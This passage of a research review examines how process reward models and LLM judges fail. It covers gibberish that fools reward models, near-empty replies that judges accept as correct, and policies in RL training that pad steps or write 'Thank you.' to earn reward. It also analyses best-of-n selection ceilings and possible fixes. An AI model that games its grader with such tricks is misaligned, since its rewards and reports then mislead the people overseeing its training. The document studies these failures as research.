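Other evidence also suggests that the search was weak. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used a different kind of search against an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on a leading benchmark, RewardBench 2. In two versions of the experiment, the meaningless text they found scored 33.6 and 43.8 on average, while answers by GPT-5 scored 17.5. The reward model grades general answers, not steps of a proof or calculation, so the result doesn't transfer directly to Qwen's PRM, but it shows that a scorer of about the same size can do very well on a benchmark and still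 have extreme weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi also note that a policy in training exploited one PRM that had resisted the gradient search.

### What sixteen traces can support

Sixteen traces are enough to show that a weakness exists. One text raised the smallest PRM's scores across a set of new problems by far more than chance would explain.

The eight new traces are too few to estimate how often the weakness would appear. If seven of them scored above 0.5, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 47% to nearly 100%. That interval also assumes the traces are a random sample of wrong solutions, but they all came from one small policy and one competition.

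The sample is also too small to show much about the two larger PRMs. Their average scores on the new traces changed by +0.057 and −0.042. Tiwari and colleagues don't report how much the change varied from trace to trace, but if its standard deviation was 0.15, the standard error of the average would be 0.15 / √8 ≈ 0.05, about as large as both changes. The settings list only one random seed, so another run might have found a better text. These results therefore can't establish that Qwen's PRM is more robust than Skywork's larger one, or that robustness improves steadily with size.

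### Near-empty replies to language-model judges

Language-model judges have accepted replies with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when a reinforcement-learning run collapsed. The policy's replies had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, typically a stock phrase that announces a solution without giving one, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them as correct.

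The judge in this setting reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's reply, and outputs only yes or no. Zhao and colleagues tested ten near-empty replies, each a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock opening in one of four languages. None contains an answer, so every yes is a false positive. The table shows the false-positive rates on the 5,000 test problems in MATH.

| Judge | Average of ten replies (%) | Most successful reply (%) |
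|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 87.7 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.7 | 88.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 17.5 | 42.6 |
| General-Verifier | 13.8 | 66.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.3 | 15.2 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, accepted a blank reply as correct on two-thirds of the problems. Larger models weren't consistently more reliable here either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model's low rate is weak evidence that it resists such replies, because its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with GPT-4o's barely more often than chance.

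Asking the judge to reason in writing and taking a majority vote over five attempts didn't reliably help. This lowered the average rate across the study's five datasets from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question worked much better, reducing the larger model's rate on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. This works because the judge can still compare the reply with the reference answer, which a PRM doesn't have.

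Zhao and colleagues trained a judge, Master-RM-7B, to reject such replies. They added 20,000 opening sentences from worked solutions, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 existing examples of judged answers. The judge rejected nearly all of the ten test replies, none of which were in its training data, and still agreed well with human graders on ordinary answers. Because the test used a fixed list, it doesn't show how the judge would do against a search for replies that fool it.

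### How the two weaknesses differ

Zhao and colleagues replaced the whole reply with text that contains no mathematics, whereas Tiwari and colleagues added text to a complete wrong solution. The ten replies from Zhao and colleagues work on many judges, while Tiwari and colleagues optimised their text for each PRM separately. Zhao and colleagues also used thousands of problems per judge, so their false-positive rates are much more precise than an average over eight traces.

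A PRM can be correct to give a near-empty reply a high score. A promise to solve the problem contains no error, so a high score is reasonable from a PRM that judges the correctness of each step. A PRM that estimates the chance of success should give it roughly the policy's usual chance of solving the problem. A judge that compares the reply with the reference answer should reject it, because the reply contains no answer.

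According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that output a verdict directly were robust. Skywork's and Qwen's PRMs also output scores directly, so the generative verifiers' failures may not apply to them.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) later tested 14 types of empty or evasive reply on seven open judges, using 471 math problems. They confirmed the weakness, but acceptance rates varied widely. The newest judge, a Qwen3.6 model from 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 replies, and a small specialised verifier accepted each of them on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen2.5-7B accepted one stock opening on 86% of problems, compared with 24% for the same phrase on MATH in Zhao and colleagues' test. Different problems, and probably different prompts, may explain the gap, so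 a single rate doesn't describe a judge well.

Lyu and colleagues also examined when such a weakness matters in training. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of replies per training step that show the pattern and are rewarded because the judge accepts them. In 12 of their 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate (the share of replies with the pattern that the judge accepts) in only six.

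In these runs, the policy did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 replies contained any of the 14 patterns, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepts them all. Lyu and colleagues therefore had to train the policy to produce the patterns more often before it would exploit them. A particular 100-token text would be far rarer still. But a PRM's graded scores could gradually lead a policy towards such a text if partial versions already score higher. The 50-token results for the smallest Skywork PRM suggest they might.

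## What scoring errors do to best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged, so a weakness in a PRM does harm only when the policy writes a trace that triggers it. With eight traces per problem, that may be rare. With a thousand, a scoring error that affects one trace in a thousand is likely to occur, and if it gives that trace a very high score, selection will pick it. The harm depends on the kind of error, where in the score range it occurs and the number of traces.

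### The false-positive ceiling

The simplest scorer outputs only yes or no. Suppose it accepts every correct trace and a fraction a of the wrong ones. If a fraction p = 0.2 of the policy's traces are correct and a = 0.1, then out of a thousand traces the scorer accepts all 200 correct ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. All 280 accepted traces have the same score, so best-of-n selection picks one at random and is right 71% of the time. Sampling another thousand traces doesn't help, because it adds accepted correct and wrong traces in the same proportion.

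For n traces, the accuracy is

[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] × p / q, where q = p + (1 − p)a.

Here q is the chance that the scorer accepts a given trace, and the bracket is the chance that it accepts at least one of the n. The bracket approaches 1 as n grows, so the accuracy approaches p / (p + (1 − p)a). Agrawal and colleagues derive this limit and call it a ceiling. With a = 0.47, the ceiling is 35%.

If the scorer rejects half of the correct traces (false negatives) but never accepts a wrong one, every accepted trace is still correct, and the policy only has to write more traces before one is accepted. The table shows the accuracy for p = 0.2, assuming that the user picks a trace at random if the scorer rejects them all.

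| Scorer | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Rejects half of the correct traces | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Accepts 10% of the wrong traces | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accepts 47% of the wrong traces | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The scorer that rejects half of the correct traces does worse than the scorer that accepts 10% of the wrong traces when there are four traces to choose from, but better when there are ten or more.

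Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives only delay convergence, but this holds only if there are no false positives. If the scorer accepts a share a of the wrong traces and rejects a share b of the correct ones, the ceiling is p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a). With a = 0.1, raising b from 0 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 71% to 56%. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a trace is correct by (1 − b) / a. Every real PRM accepts some wrong traces, so a stricter cut-off raises the ceiling only if it removes a larger fraction of the accepted wrong traces than of the accepted correct ones.

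The ceiling applies to each problem separately, and it is lowest for problems the policy rarely solves, where help is most needed. With a = 0.1, it is 98% for a problem the policy solves 80% of the time but 17% for one it solves 2% of the time. A PRM may also accept a larger share of wrong traces on hard problems, which would lower the ceiling further.

Published error rates allow only a rough estimate of a for real PRMs. PRMBench measures errors on single steps, not whole traces. On ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM finds the first error in 55.2% of wrong Omni-MATH traces and passes 83.0% of correct ones. It therefore accepts at most 44.8% of the wrong traces, and probably fewer, because it also rejects a trace when it flags a step other than the first error. With b = 0.17 and p = 0.2, the ceiling would be at least 32%. In practice, PRMs rank traces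 by a graded score rather than accept or reject them, so selection can do better or worse than this.

### Graded scores and the top of the range

When scores are graded, best-of-n selection picks the trace with the highest score. As n grows, that trace comes from higher in the score range, so the accuracy of selection depends on the share of correct traces there, not on the scorer's average accuracy.

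Suppose a hard problem has p = 0.05, and 10% of the correct traces and 0.5% of the wrong ones score above 0.95. Out of 100,000 traces, 5,000 are correct and 500 of those score above 0.95, along with 475 of the 95,000 wrong ones. So 51% of the traces scoring above 0.95 are correct. If the share of wrong traces scoring that high doubles to 1%, there are 950 of them, and only 34% of the traces above 0.95 are correct.

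This change would barely affect an average. If the extra 475 wrong traces had risen from 0.3 to 0.96, the mean score of all the wrong traces would have gone up by 0.003. Tiwari and colleagues report average score changes for reworded traces to two decimal places, which is too coarse to show such an effect. An edit that leaves most wrong traces' scores unchanged but raises one in two hundred to the top can matter more for selection than one that raises them all slightly.

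Scoring errors among the top-scoring traces matter only if n is large enough for the sample to include such traces. In the original example, fewer than 1% of traces score above 0.95. A sample of 16 contains at least one of them about one time in seven, while a sample of 300 does about 95% of the time.

Accuracy can also fall as n grows, which is impossible with the yes/no scorers in the table. Suppose that p = 0.2 and that traces fall into three bands:

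- Above 0.99 are 0.1% of the correct traces and 0.2% of the wrong ones.
- Between 0.9 and 0.99 are 60% of the correct traces and 5% of the wrong ones.
- Below 0.9 are all the rest.

If the scores within each band carry no information about correctness, the accuracy of best-of-n selection is:

| n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

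In the middle band, 75% of traces are correct, and with 16 or 64 traces the winner usually comes from there. In the top band, only 11% are correct. Fewer than two in a thousand traces fall in the top band, but with 1,024 traces the winner comes from it 84% of the time. So selection with 1,024 traces is barely better than taking one at random, even though the scorer separates correct and wrong traces well almost everywhere.

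An effect like this could explain why accuracy fell when Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier to select from more than about 400 traces. Lightman and colleagues' PRM showed no such drop, so the number of traces at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the scorer and the policy, and may be larger than any number people use.

### Program tests as a scorer

Programming allows a cleaner test of the ceiling, because researchers can check a program against more tests than the scorer uses. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used two sets of short programming tasks, collecting at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The original tests for each task served as the yes/no scorer. The researchers then checked which accepted programs were really correct by using extended versions of the two sets, with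 many more tests.

Weaker models had a larger share of their accepted programs fail the extended tests. For some models, that share was so large that no number of attempts could match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. The formula for the ceiling predicts part of the pattern without this explanation, since a lower p means a lower ceiling even if the tests accept the same share of every model's wrong programs.

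They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. In this set-up, the model tries again until a program passes the tests or it runs out of attempts. Their mathematical model uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Of the tasks, 58% are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. From these values, the chance that each attempt ends the search with a correct or a wrong program is:

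| Attempt | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% |

By the third attempt, 97% of the unsolved tasks are hard ones, on which an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy is to stop after two attempts. In the experiments, with the harm set at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. If a wrong program is no worse than no program, making more attempts is never worse than stopping.

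For a math student who needs a final answer, a wrong answer is often no worse than a blank, since both score zero. But if someone uses the selected traces to train another model, each wrong trace damages the training data. Stroebl and colleagues expect the same ceiling in other fields, but they measured it only for code. They also distinguish accepting or rejecting a single solution from ranking several. Best-of-n selection with a PRM is ranking, where extra samples can make the result worse even when they are free.

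### A small average error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how bad ranking can get. They measure the quality of a scorer by ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true reward on the policy's own outputs. For a math problem, the true reward is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one. If constants and a logarithm are left out, the loss in accuracy compared with a policy that writes only correct traces is at most about

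1 / (pn) + ε√n.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because the sample is more likely to include a correct trace, and the second grows because the sample is more likely to include a trace whose score is far too high. The bound is smallest when n is proportional to (1 / (pε))^(2/3), so it makes sense to sample more traces when the problem is harder or the scorer is more accurate.

Even if a scorer's average error is small, best-of-n can often select a wrong trace when n is large. For example, a hypothetical scorer might give every correct trace 0.99 and nearly every wrong trace 0, except that one trace in a thousand is wrong and gets 1.0. Its average squared error is only about 0.001, but the chance that best-of-n selects one of these wrong traces is 1.6% with 16 traces and 63% with 1,000.

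Huang and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the loss grows roughly like ε√n for any given ε. A PRM with the same ε could do no harm at large n if its largest errors were underestimates. In their experiment on GSM8K, the reward of the selected answers kept rising as n increased, while their accuracy first rose and then fell, for several policies. The scorer was OASST, a general reward model rather than a PRM, so we can infer little from the experiment about the n at which a PRM would fail.

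Huang and colleagues also propose a different selection rule, called inference-time pessimism. It computes a floor λ from the sampled scores and gives a trace with score r the weight max(0, (r − λ) / β), where β is an adjustable setting. It then draws a trace with probability proportional to its weight. A trace at 1.0 gets only a little more weight than one at 0.95, so rare inflated traces are seldom chosen, however many traces are sampled. In the three-band example, picking at random from all traces above 0.9 would be right 74% of the time for any large n, compared with 21% for picking the highest-scoring trace out of 1,024. The rule can't help if inflated traces are common, and the user has to choose β.

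### Errors in step-by-step search

When a PRM selects each step instead of a finished trace, the same calculation applies at every step, so a good scorer is much more valuable and a poor one much more harmful. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the policy gets each one right with probability 0.2. The policy alone would write a correct solution about once in ten million tries. With a scorer that accepts every correct step and rejects every wrong one, it would need about five tries per step, or 50 single-step tries for the whole solution.

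If the scorer rejects half of the correct steps, the policy needs about 100 tries but still reaches a correct solution. If the scorer instead accepts 10% of the wrong steps, each accepted step is correct with probability 0.71, and all ten are correct only 3.5% of the time. Even if it accepts 1% of the wrong steps, all ten are correct only 68% of the time.

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove that a learned step checker can greatly amplify a weak policy, and that the rate of incorrect solutions depends on how often the checker accepts wrong steps. They assume that the class of models being trained contains an ideal checker, and that an expert marks the first wrong step during training.

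Balcan and colleagues also find that, in some cases, a checker accepts far more errors when trained on fixed data than when trained on the traces that its own choices produce. Its decisions determine which partial solutions it checks next, so in use it can receive traces that were almost absent from a fixed training set. Existing PRMs mostly learned from fixed data, much of it generated by older policies.

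### A PRM with reasoning models

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM on traces that probably differ from its training data. At each step, a policy wrote five continuations, the PRM scored them, and the highest-scoring one became part of the trace. The seven policies were four standard math models and three reasoning models, which write a long passage of exploration and self-checking before the solution. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without and with the PRM.

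| Policy | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| *Reasoning* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
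| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |

The standard models improved in all twelve comparisons, by up to 14.6 percentage points. The reasoning models got worse in eight of nine, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Several of these losses are small enough to be due to chance, since the standard error of a single accuracy measurement on 500 problems is about two points, but the direction is consistent.

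The exception is DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench, which rose from 24% to 41.5% with the PRM. This is higher than its score for the best of four unguided attempts (32%), which happened in no other row. The result could be a misprint or a real effect. Dontsov and colleagues don't discuss it, though it doesn't fit their conclusion that the PRM fails to help reasoning models.

The PRM failed to help partly because some models had little room to improve. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B solved 74% of problems in one attempt and 75% in at least one of four, so even a perfect scorer choosing among four finished traces would have gained only one point. Mathstral-7B had more room, at 40% and 58%. But limited room doesn't explain why the PRM made results worse, and DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B lost accuracy on MATH500 even though it had 11 points to gain.

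The baselines for the reasoning models also look low. On MATH500, gpt-oss-20b was only six points ahead of the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some of the long traces may have been cut off before reaching an answer. If so, the PRM could have changed the results just by giving higher scores to longer or shorter steps.

Dontsov and colleagues blame the PRM's reliance on surface style. They used the PRM's internal activity at each layer to fit linear formulas that predict its score for a step. The early layers predicted almost nothing about the scores of standard models' solutions, but for reasoning models' solutions, the second layer explained more than 60% of the variation in scores. This suggests that fairly shallow properties of the text largely determine how the PRM scores those solutions.

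The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Of 50 features that were more active on reasoning models' traces, 40 responded to formatting such as spacing, punctuation and special characters. This is limited evidence that formatting affects the scores, because the researchers chose features that distinguish two kinds of trace that look different on the page, so many were bound to reflect formatting. Switching those features off and scoring the traces again would show whether they affect the scores.

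A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve style, is that the PRM may filter out self-checking. A reasoning model often writes a step such as "Wait, is that correct?" and then finds a mistake. Such a step contains no result, and a PRM trained on tidy solutions has little basis for scoring it. If the PRM scores a confident next calculation higher, it removes the checking that makes these models accurate. Comparing how often traces contain such checks with and without the PRM would test this.

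### When a PRM beats a vote

Majority voting needs no scorer, so a PRM is useful for selection only if it does better than a vote. With enough traces, voting is right only on problems where the correct answer is the most common one. Best-of-n selection with an imperfect scorer is right some of the time on both these problems and the others. With p = 0.2 and a = 0.1, its accuracy is at most 71%. If no single wrong answer reaches 20% of the traces, the accuracy of voting approaches 100%, and using the scorer instead lowers it. If one common mistake accounts for 30% of the traces, voting accuracy approaches zero and selecting with the scorer is much more accurate.

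PRMs lead in most published comparisons, by between 1.4 points (Qwen's smaller PRM on best-of-8 selection) and 11.6 points (Lightman and colleagues' PRM on recent exams).

Weighted voting is much less sensitive to rare inflated traces than best-of-n selection is. With many traces, each answer's total is proportional to the share of traces that give it times their average score. If the right answer has 20% of the traces with an average of 0.7 and a wrong answer has 30% with an average of 0.4, the right answer wins by 0.14 to 0.12. Raising one in 200 of the wrong answer's traces to 1.0 adds less than 0.001 to its total, but raising all of them by 0.1 brings the total to 0.15, and the wrong answer wins. Weighted voting is therefore more vulnerable to edits that raise many scores a little than to edits that raise a few scores to the top, and the reverse is true of best-of-n selection.

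The most extreme edits should do little harm in best-of-n selection, because a policy almost never produces them unprompted. At the rate Lyu and colleagues found for empty or evasive replies before training, about 0.2% of 16-reply samples and about 10% of 1,000-reply samples would contain at least one.

The milder edits, however, resemble what policies do in ordinary writing, where they restate results and vary the order of steps. Among a few hundred traces for one problem, some wrong ones may contain the kind of padding that raises a mean score. The editing experiments measured how far such changes move a score, but not how often a policy makes them on its own. Researchers could find out by sampling about a thousand traces per problem, grading the highest-scoring ones by hand, and checking whether the wrong ones among them contain more padding than other wrong traces. Drawing smaller samples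 from the same pool would also show how accuracy changes with n.

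## What happens when a policy is trained on step scores

Unlike best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce high-scoring traces more often, so a scoring error that once affected one trace in ten thousand can end up affecting nearly all of them. Since 2024, several groups have trained small policies on step scores and seen this happen. Which errors the policies learned to exploit depended largely on how training combined the step scores.

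### Why training presses harder on a scorer

Selection from n traces makes any particular trace at most n times as likely as before. If the policy uses a certain trick once in 100,000 traces, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in 100,000. Training has no such limit. A common objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If training continued until this objective could rise no further, the policy would be

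π*(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(R(τ) / β) / Z,

where π₀ is the original policy and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trace that scores 0.5 higher than another therefore gains on it by a factor of exp(0.5 / β). With β = 0.1, that factor is about 148. With β = 0.001, which two of the projects below used, a lead of only 0.01 is worth a factor of about 22,000.

Real training stops well short of this limit, and it can reinforce a trick only if the policy sometimes uses it, as Lyu and colleagues found with empty replies. But even a small run, with 64 problems per update and eight traces per problem, produces 256,000 traces in 500 updates, so there are many chances for a trick to appear. Once an update makes a trick more common, the next batch contains more examples of it to reinforce.

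### Repeated steps and a growing sum

Standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all the steps, so a trace can get a higher total reward just by having more steps. The wrong rolls trace, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, gets 2.2, while a correct trace with four steps at 0.95 gets 3.8. If the policy adds two restatements at 0.9 to the wrong trace, its total rises to 4.0, more than the correct trace, and with ten restatements it rises to 11.2.

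Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed that a policy learns to exploit step scores on its own. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with known answers. In their settings, a right answer earned 5 points and each step earned its PRM score, which is at most 1, so six extra steps scoring 0.9 each added more reward than a right answer.

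The policy began to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern" (0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96), and eventually wrote single words and an emoji. Those last steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each still added to the total. The scores added up to 146.42, so the trace must have had more than 140 steps.

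The PRM had learned from hard rollout labels. A line such as "Understand pattern" barely changes the completer's chance of reaching the right answer, so most such lines would be labeled "correct". This probably explains the high scores, although Gao and colleagues don't test it.

Two proposed fixes, clip and delta, change the step rewards. Clip replaces each step's reward r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a chosen threshold, so steps that score at least η get zero and lower-scoring steps get a negative reward. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets no step reward because the answer check already covers it. Delta's step rewards add up to the first step's score because the other scores cancel. The table applies both rules to the example, with η = 0.9 and the restatements placed after the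 first step.

| Trace | Plain sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls trace (wrong) | 2.2 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| Rolls trace with ten restatements | 11.2 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| Correct trace, four steps at 0.95 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.95 |

Padding no longer increases the reward under either rule. Delta gives the wrong trace and the correct one almost the same total, so the reward for a right answer has to separate them. The step scores still affect learning because, for every step except the last, the rewards from that step onward add up to its score. Step 2 of the rolls trace gets credit of 0.8 and step 3 gets 0.2, whatever follows.

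The next table shows accuracy on the MATH test set after training. "Greedy" means the policy always picks its most likely next token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Right answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Right answer and ORM | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Right answer and PRM, first epoch | 11.2 | 14.7 |
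| Right answer and PRM with clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Right answer and PRM with delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Right answer and PRM with both | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Training on the plain process reward model (PRM) scores more than halved the policy's greedy accuracy in one epoch. Rescaling the scores to a standard range only delayed the drop, with accuracy at 29.7% after the second epoch and 12.4% after the fifth. The outcome reward model (ORM) neither lowered nor improved accuracy, presumably because the training already had the true answers.

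The fixes clearly prevent the collapse, but the evidence that the PRM then helps is weaker. With both fixes, greedy accuracy was 0.9 points higher than with the right-answer reward alone, though each accuracy on this test set has a standard error of about 0.65 points. Still, when Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models with up to 7 billion parameters, the step rewards improved every measure except one model's greedy accuracy.

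A length penalty is a less reliable remedy. In tests on artificially padded solutions, Gao and colleagues found that repetitive solutions could still score higher under a fixed penalty per step, because any filler step that scores above the penalty raises the total. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) instead instructs its PRM to flag circular reasoning and deducts 0.3 from a trace that loops without reaching the exact answer.

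### DeepSeek's choice of rules

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained without step scores. For math, a program rewarded the model when its final answer matched the known one, and the model also received a reward for using the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the first version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME problems during training. So a policy can learn long chains of reasoning, including checking and correcting its own work, without being rewarded for individual steps.

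DeepSeek did try PRMs early on. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons it gave for dropping them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the PRM to keep up complicates the whole process.

The revised paper's section on reward design says that ORMs, like PRMs, are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. It gives no measurements there, so outsiders can't tell how long the PRM stayed useful or how the policy exploited it. The claim is plausible given the scale of training, since R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 traces in each, or about 5.3 million in total.

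DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general requests, where no program can check the answer. It limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Its decision about PRMs fits a wider policy of using learned scorers only briefly and only where rules don't work. A rule that compares final answers is also not enough for math problems that call for a proof.

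### A scorer that learns alongside the policy

PRIME, another method from early 2025, accepts the cost of retraining and makes it part of every update. It needs no step labels, because it builds on a way of getting step scores from final answers described in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The method starts with two copies of a language model. One stays fixed as a reference, and the other learns to give right-answer traces a higher probability than the reference does and wrong-answer traces a lower one. The score of a trace y is

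log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π_φ is the trained copy and π_ref the reference. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. If the trained copy finds step 3 of the rolls trace half as likely as the reference does, the step gets log 0.5 = −0.69. A step that it finds 1.2 times as likely gets +0.18. Researchers call such a scorer an implicit PRM. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to its training brought no further improvement.

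In PRIME, the policy generates a batch of traces and a program checks the final answers. The implicit PRM scores every token and also learns from the new answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. The token scores feed directly into the estimate of how much better or worse than expected the policy did, according to another survey, *Beyond Pipelines* (2025). If the policy starts producing wrong traces that score well, the answer check marks them as wrong and the implicit PRM learns to lower their scores.

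This protection is limited by the answer check. A trace that reaches the right answer through a bad step still counts as a good example, and without known answers the scorer can't update at all. A frozen implicit PRM may also score unfamiliar text inaccurately. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that implicit step rewards fit their training data as well as explicit ones but often generalise poorly. Frequent updates reduce this problem because the scorer keeps learning from recent traces.

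### The minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues argue in *Stop Summation* (2025) that summing step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest step score as the policy's reward instead. Under this rule, the rolls trace gets 0.2 with or without the ten restatements, and the correct trace gets 0.95.

To implement this, PURE multiplies each step's score by a weight that is much larger for low scores:

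rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ / T) / [exp(−r₁ / T) + … + exp(−rₙ / T)].

With T = 0.1, the paper's setting, the new rewards for the rolls trace are about 0.001, 0.001, 0.146 and 0.080, which add up to 0.228, close to the minimum of 0.2. Ten restatements raise the total only to 0.233. The rest of the training code can still add up rewards.

The choice between summing step scores and using minimum-style rewards also changes which steps are penalized. In one trace from Cheng and colleagues' training, the policy spends three steps describing how it will rotate a complex number and six steps doing it, some of them wrongly. Their PRM gives incorrect steps negative scores. When they credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, the three planning steps got 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps got negative totals, including one the PRM had scored at 0.90, so a policy trained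 this way learns to plan rather than solve. With the minimum-style rewards, every step got a small negative total, and the first incorrect step got the largest penalty.

Runs that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of step scores collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. This happened even when a tenth of the problems also carried a reward for the right answer. Training on the minimum step score was stable for more than 200 training steps. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks for the best saved version from each run.

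| Starting model | Before training | PRM only (minimum) | Right answers only | PRM, plus answers for a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training with a PRM built from human labels thus improved the policy about as much as training with the true answers did. The runs with a PRM also reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the combined reward's lead in the last column comes from one benchmark of 40 competition problems, on which it reached 82.5% and the other two rewards each reached 60.0%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the three averages are 46.0, 45.4 and 45.3. For the other two models, the combined reward still leads by more than two points without that benchmark.

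The minimum has its own weakness, because an empty trace has no step that can score low. A single opening line that scores 1.0 beats the correct trace, which scores 0.95. In every run with only PRM rewards, the policy eventually learned to exploit this. In the main run, at about training step 270, the PRM reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply, and the policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A step's score doesn't depend on what follows, so the PRM can't lower the score of a polite first line for being the whole solution.

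Known answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems were enough to prevent empty replies, which earn nothing on those problems. Training can still fail in other ways. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM rewards, the policy began to write long, repetitive traces that the answer check still accepted, and training collapsed within five updates after the first of these appeared. Marking traces as wrong when a program detected repetition didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

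### Two runs on competition problems

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME problems with PRM scores as the only reward. One run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and scored each trace by its last step. The other used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM and scored each trace by its lowest-scoring step. Neither method sums the step scores, so a policy couldn't raise its reward by accumulating scores over more steps.

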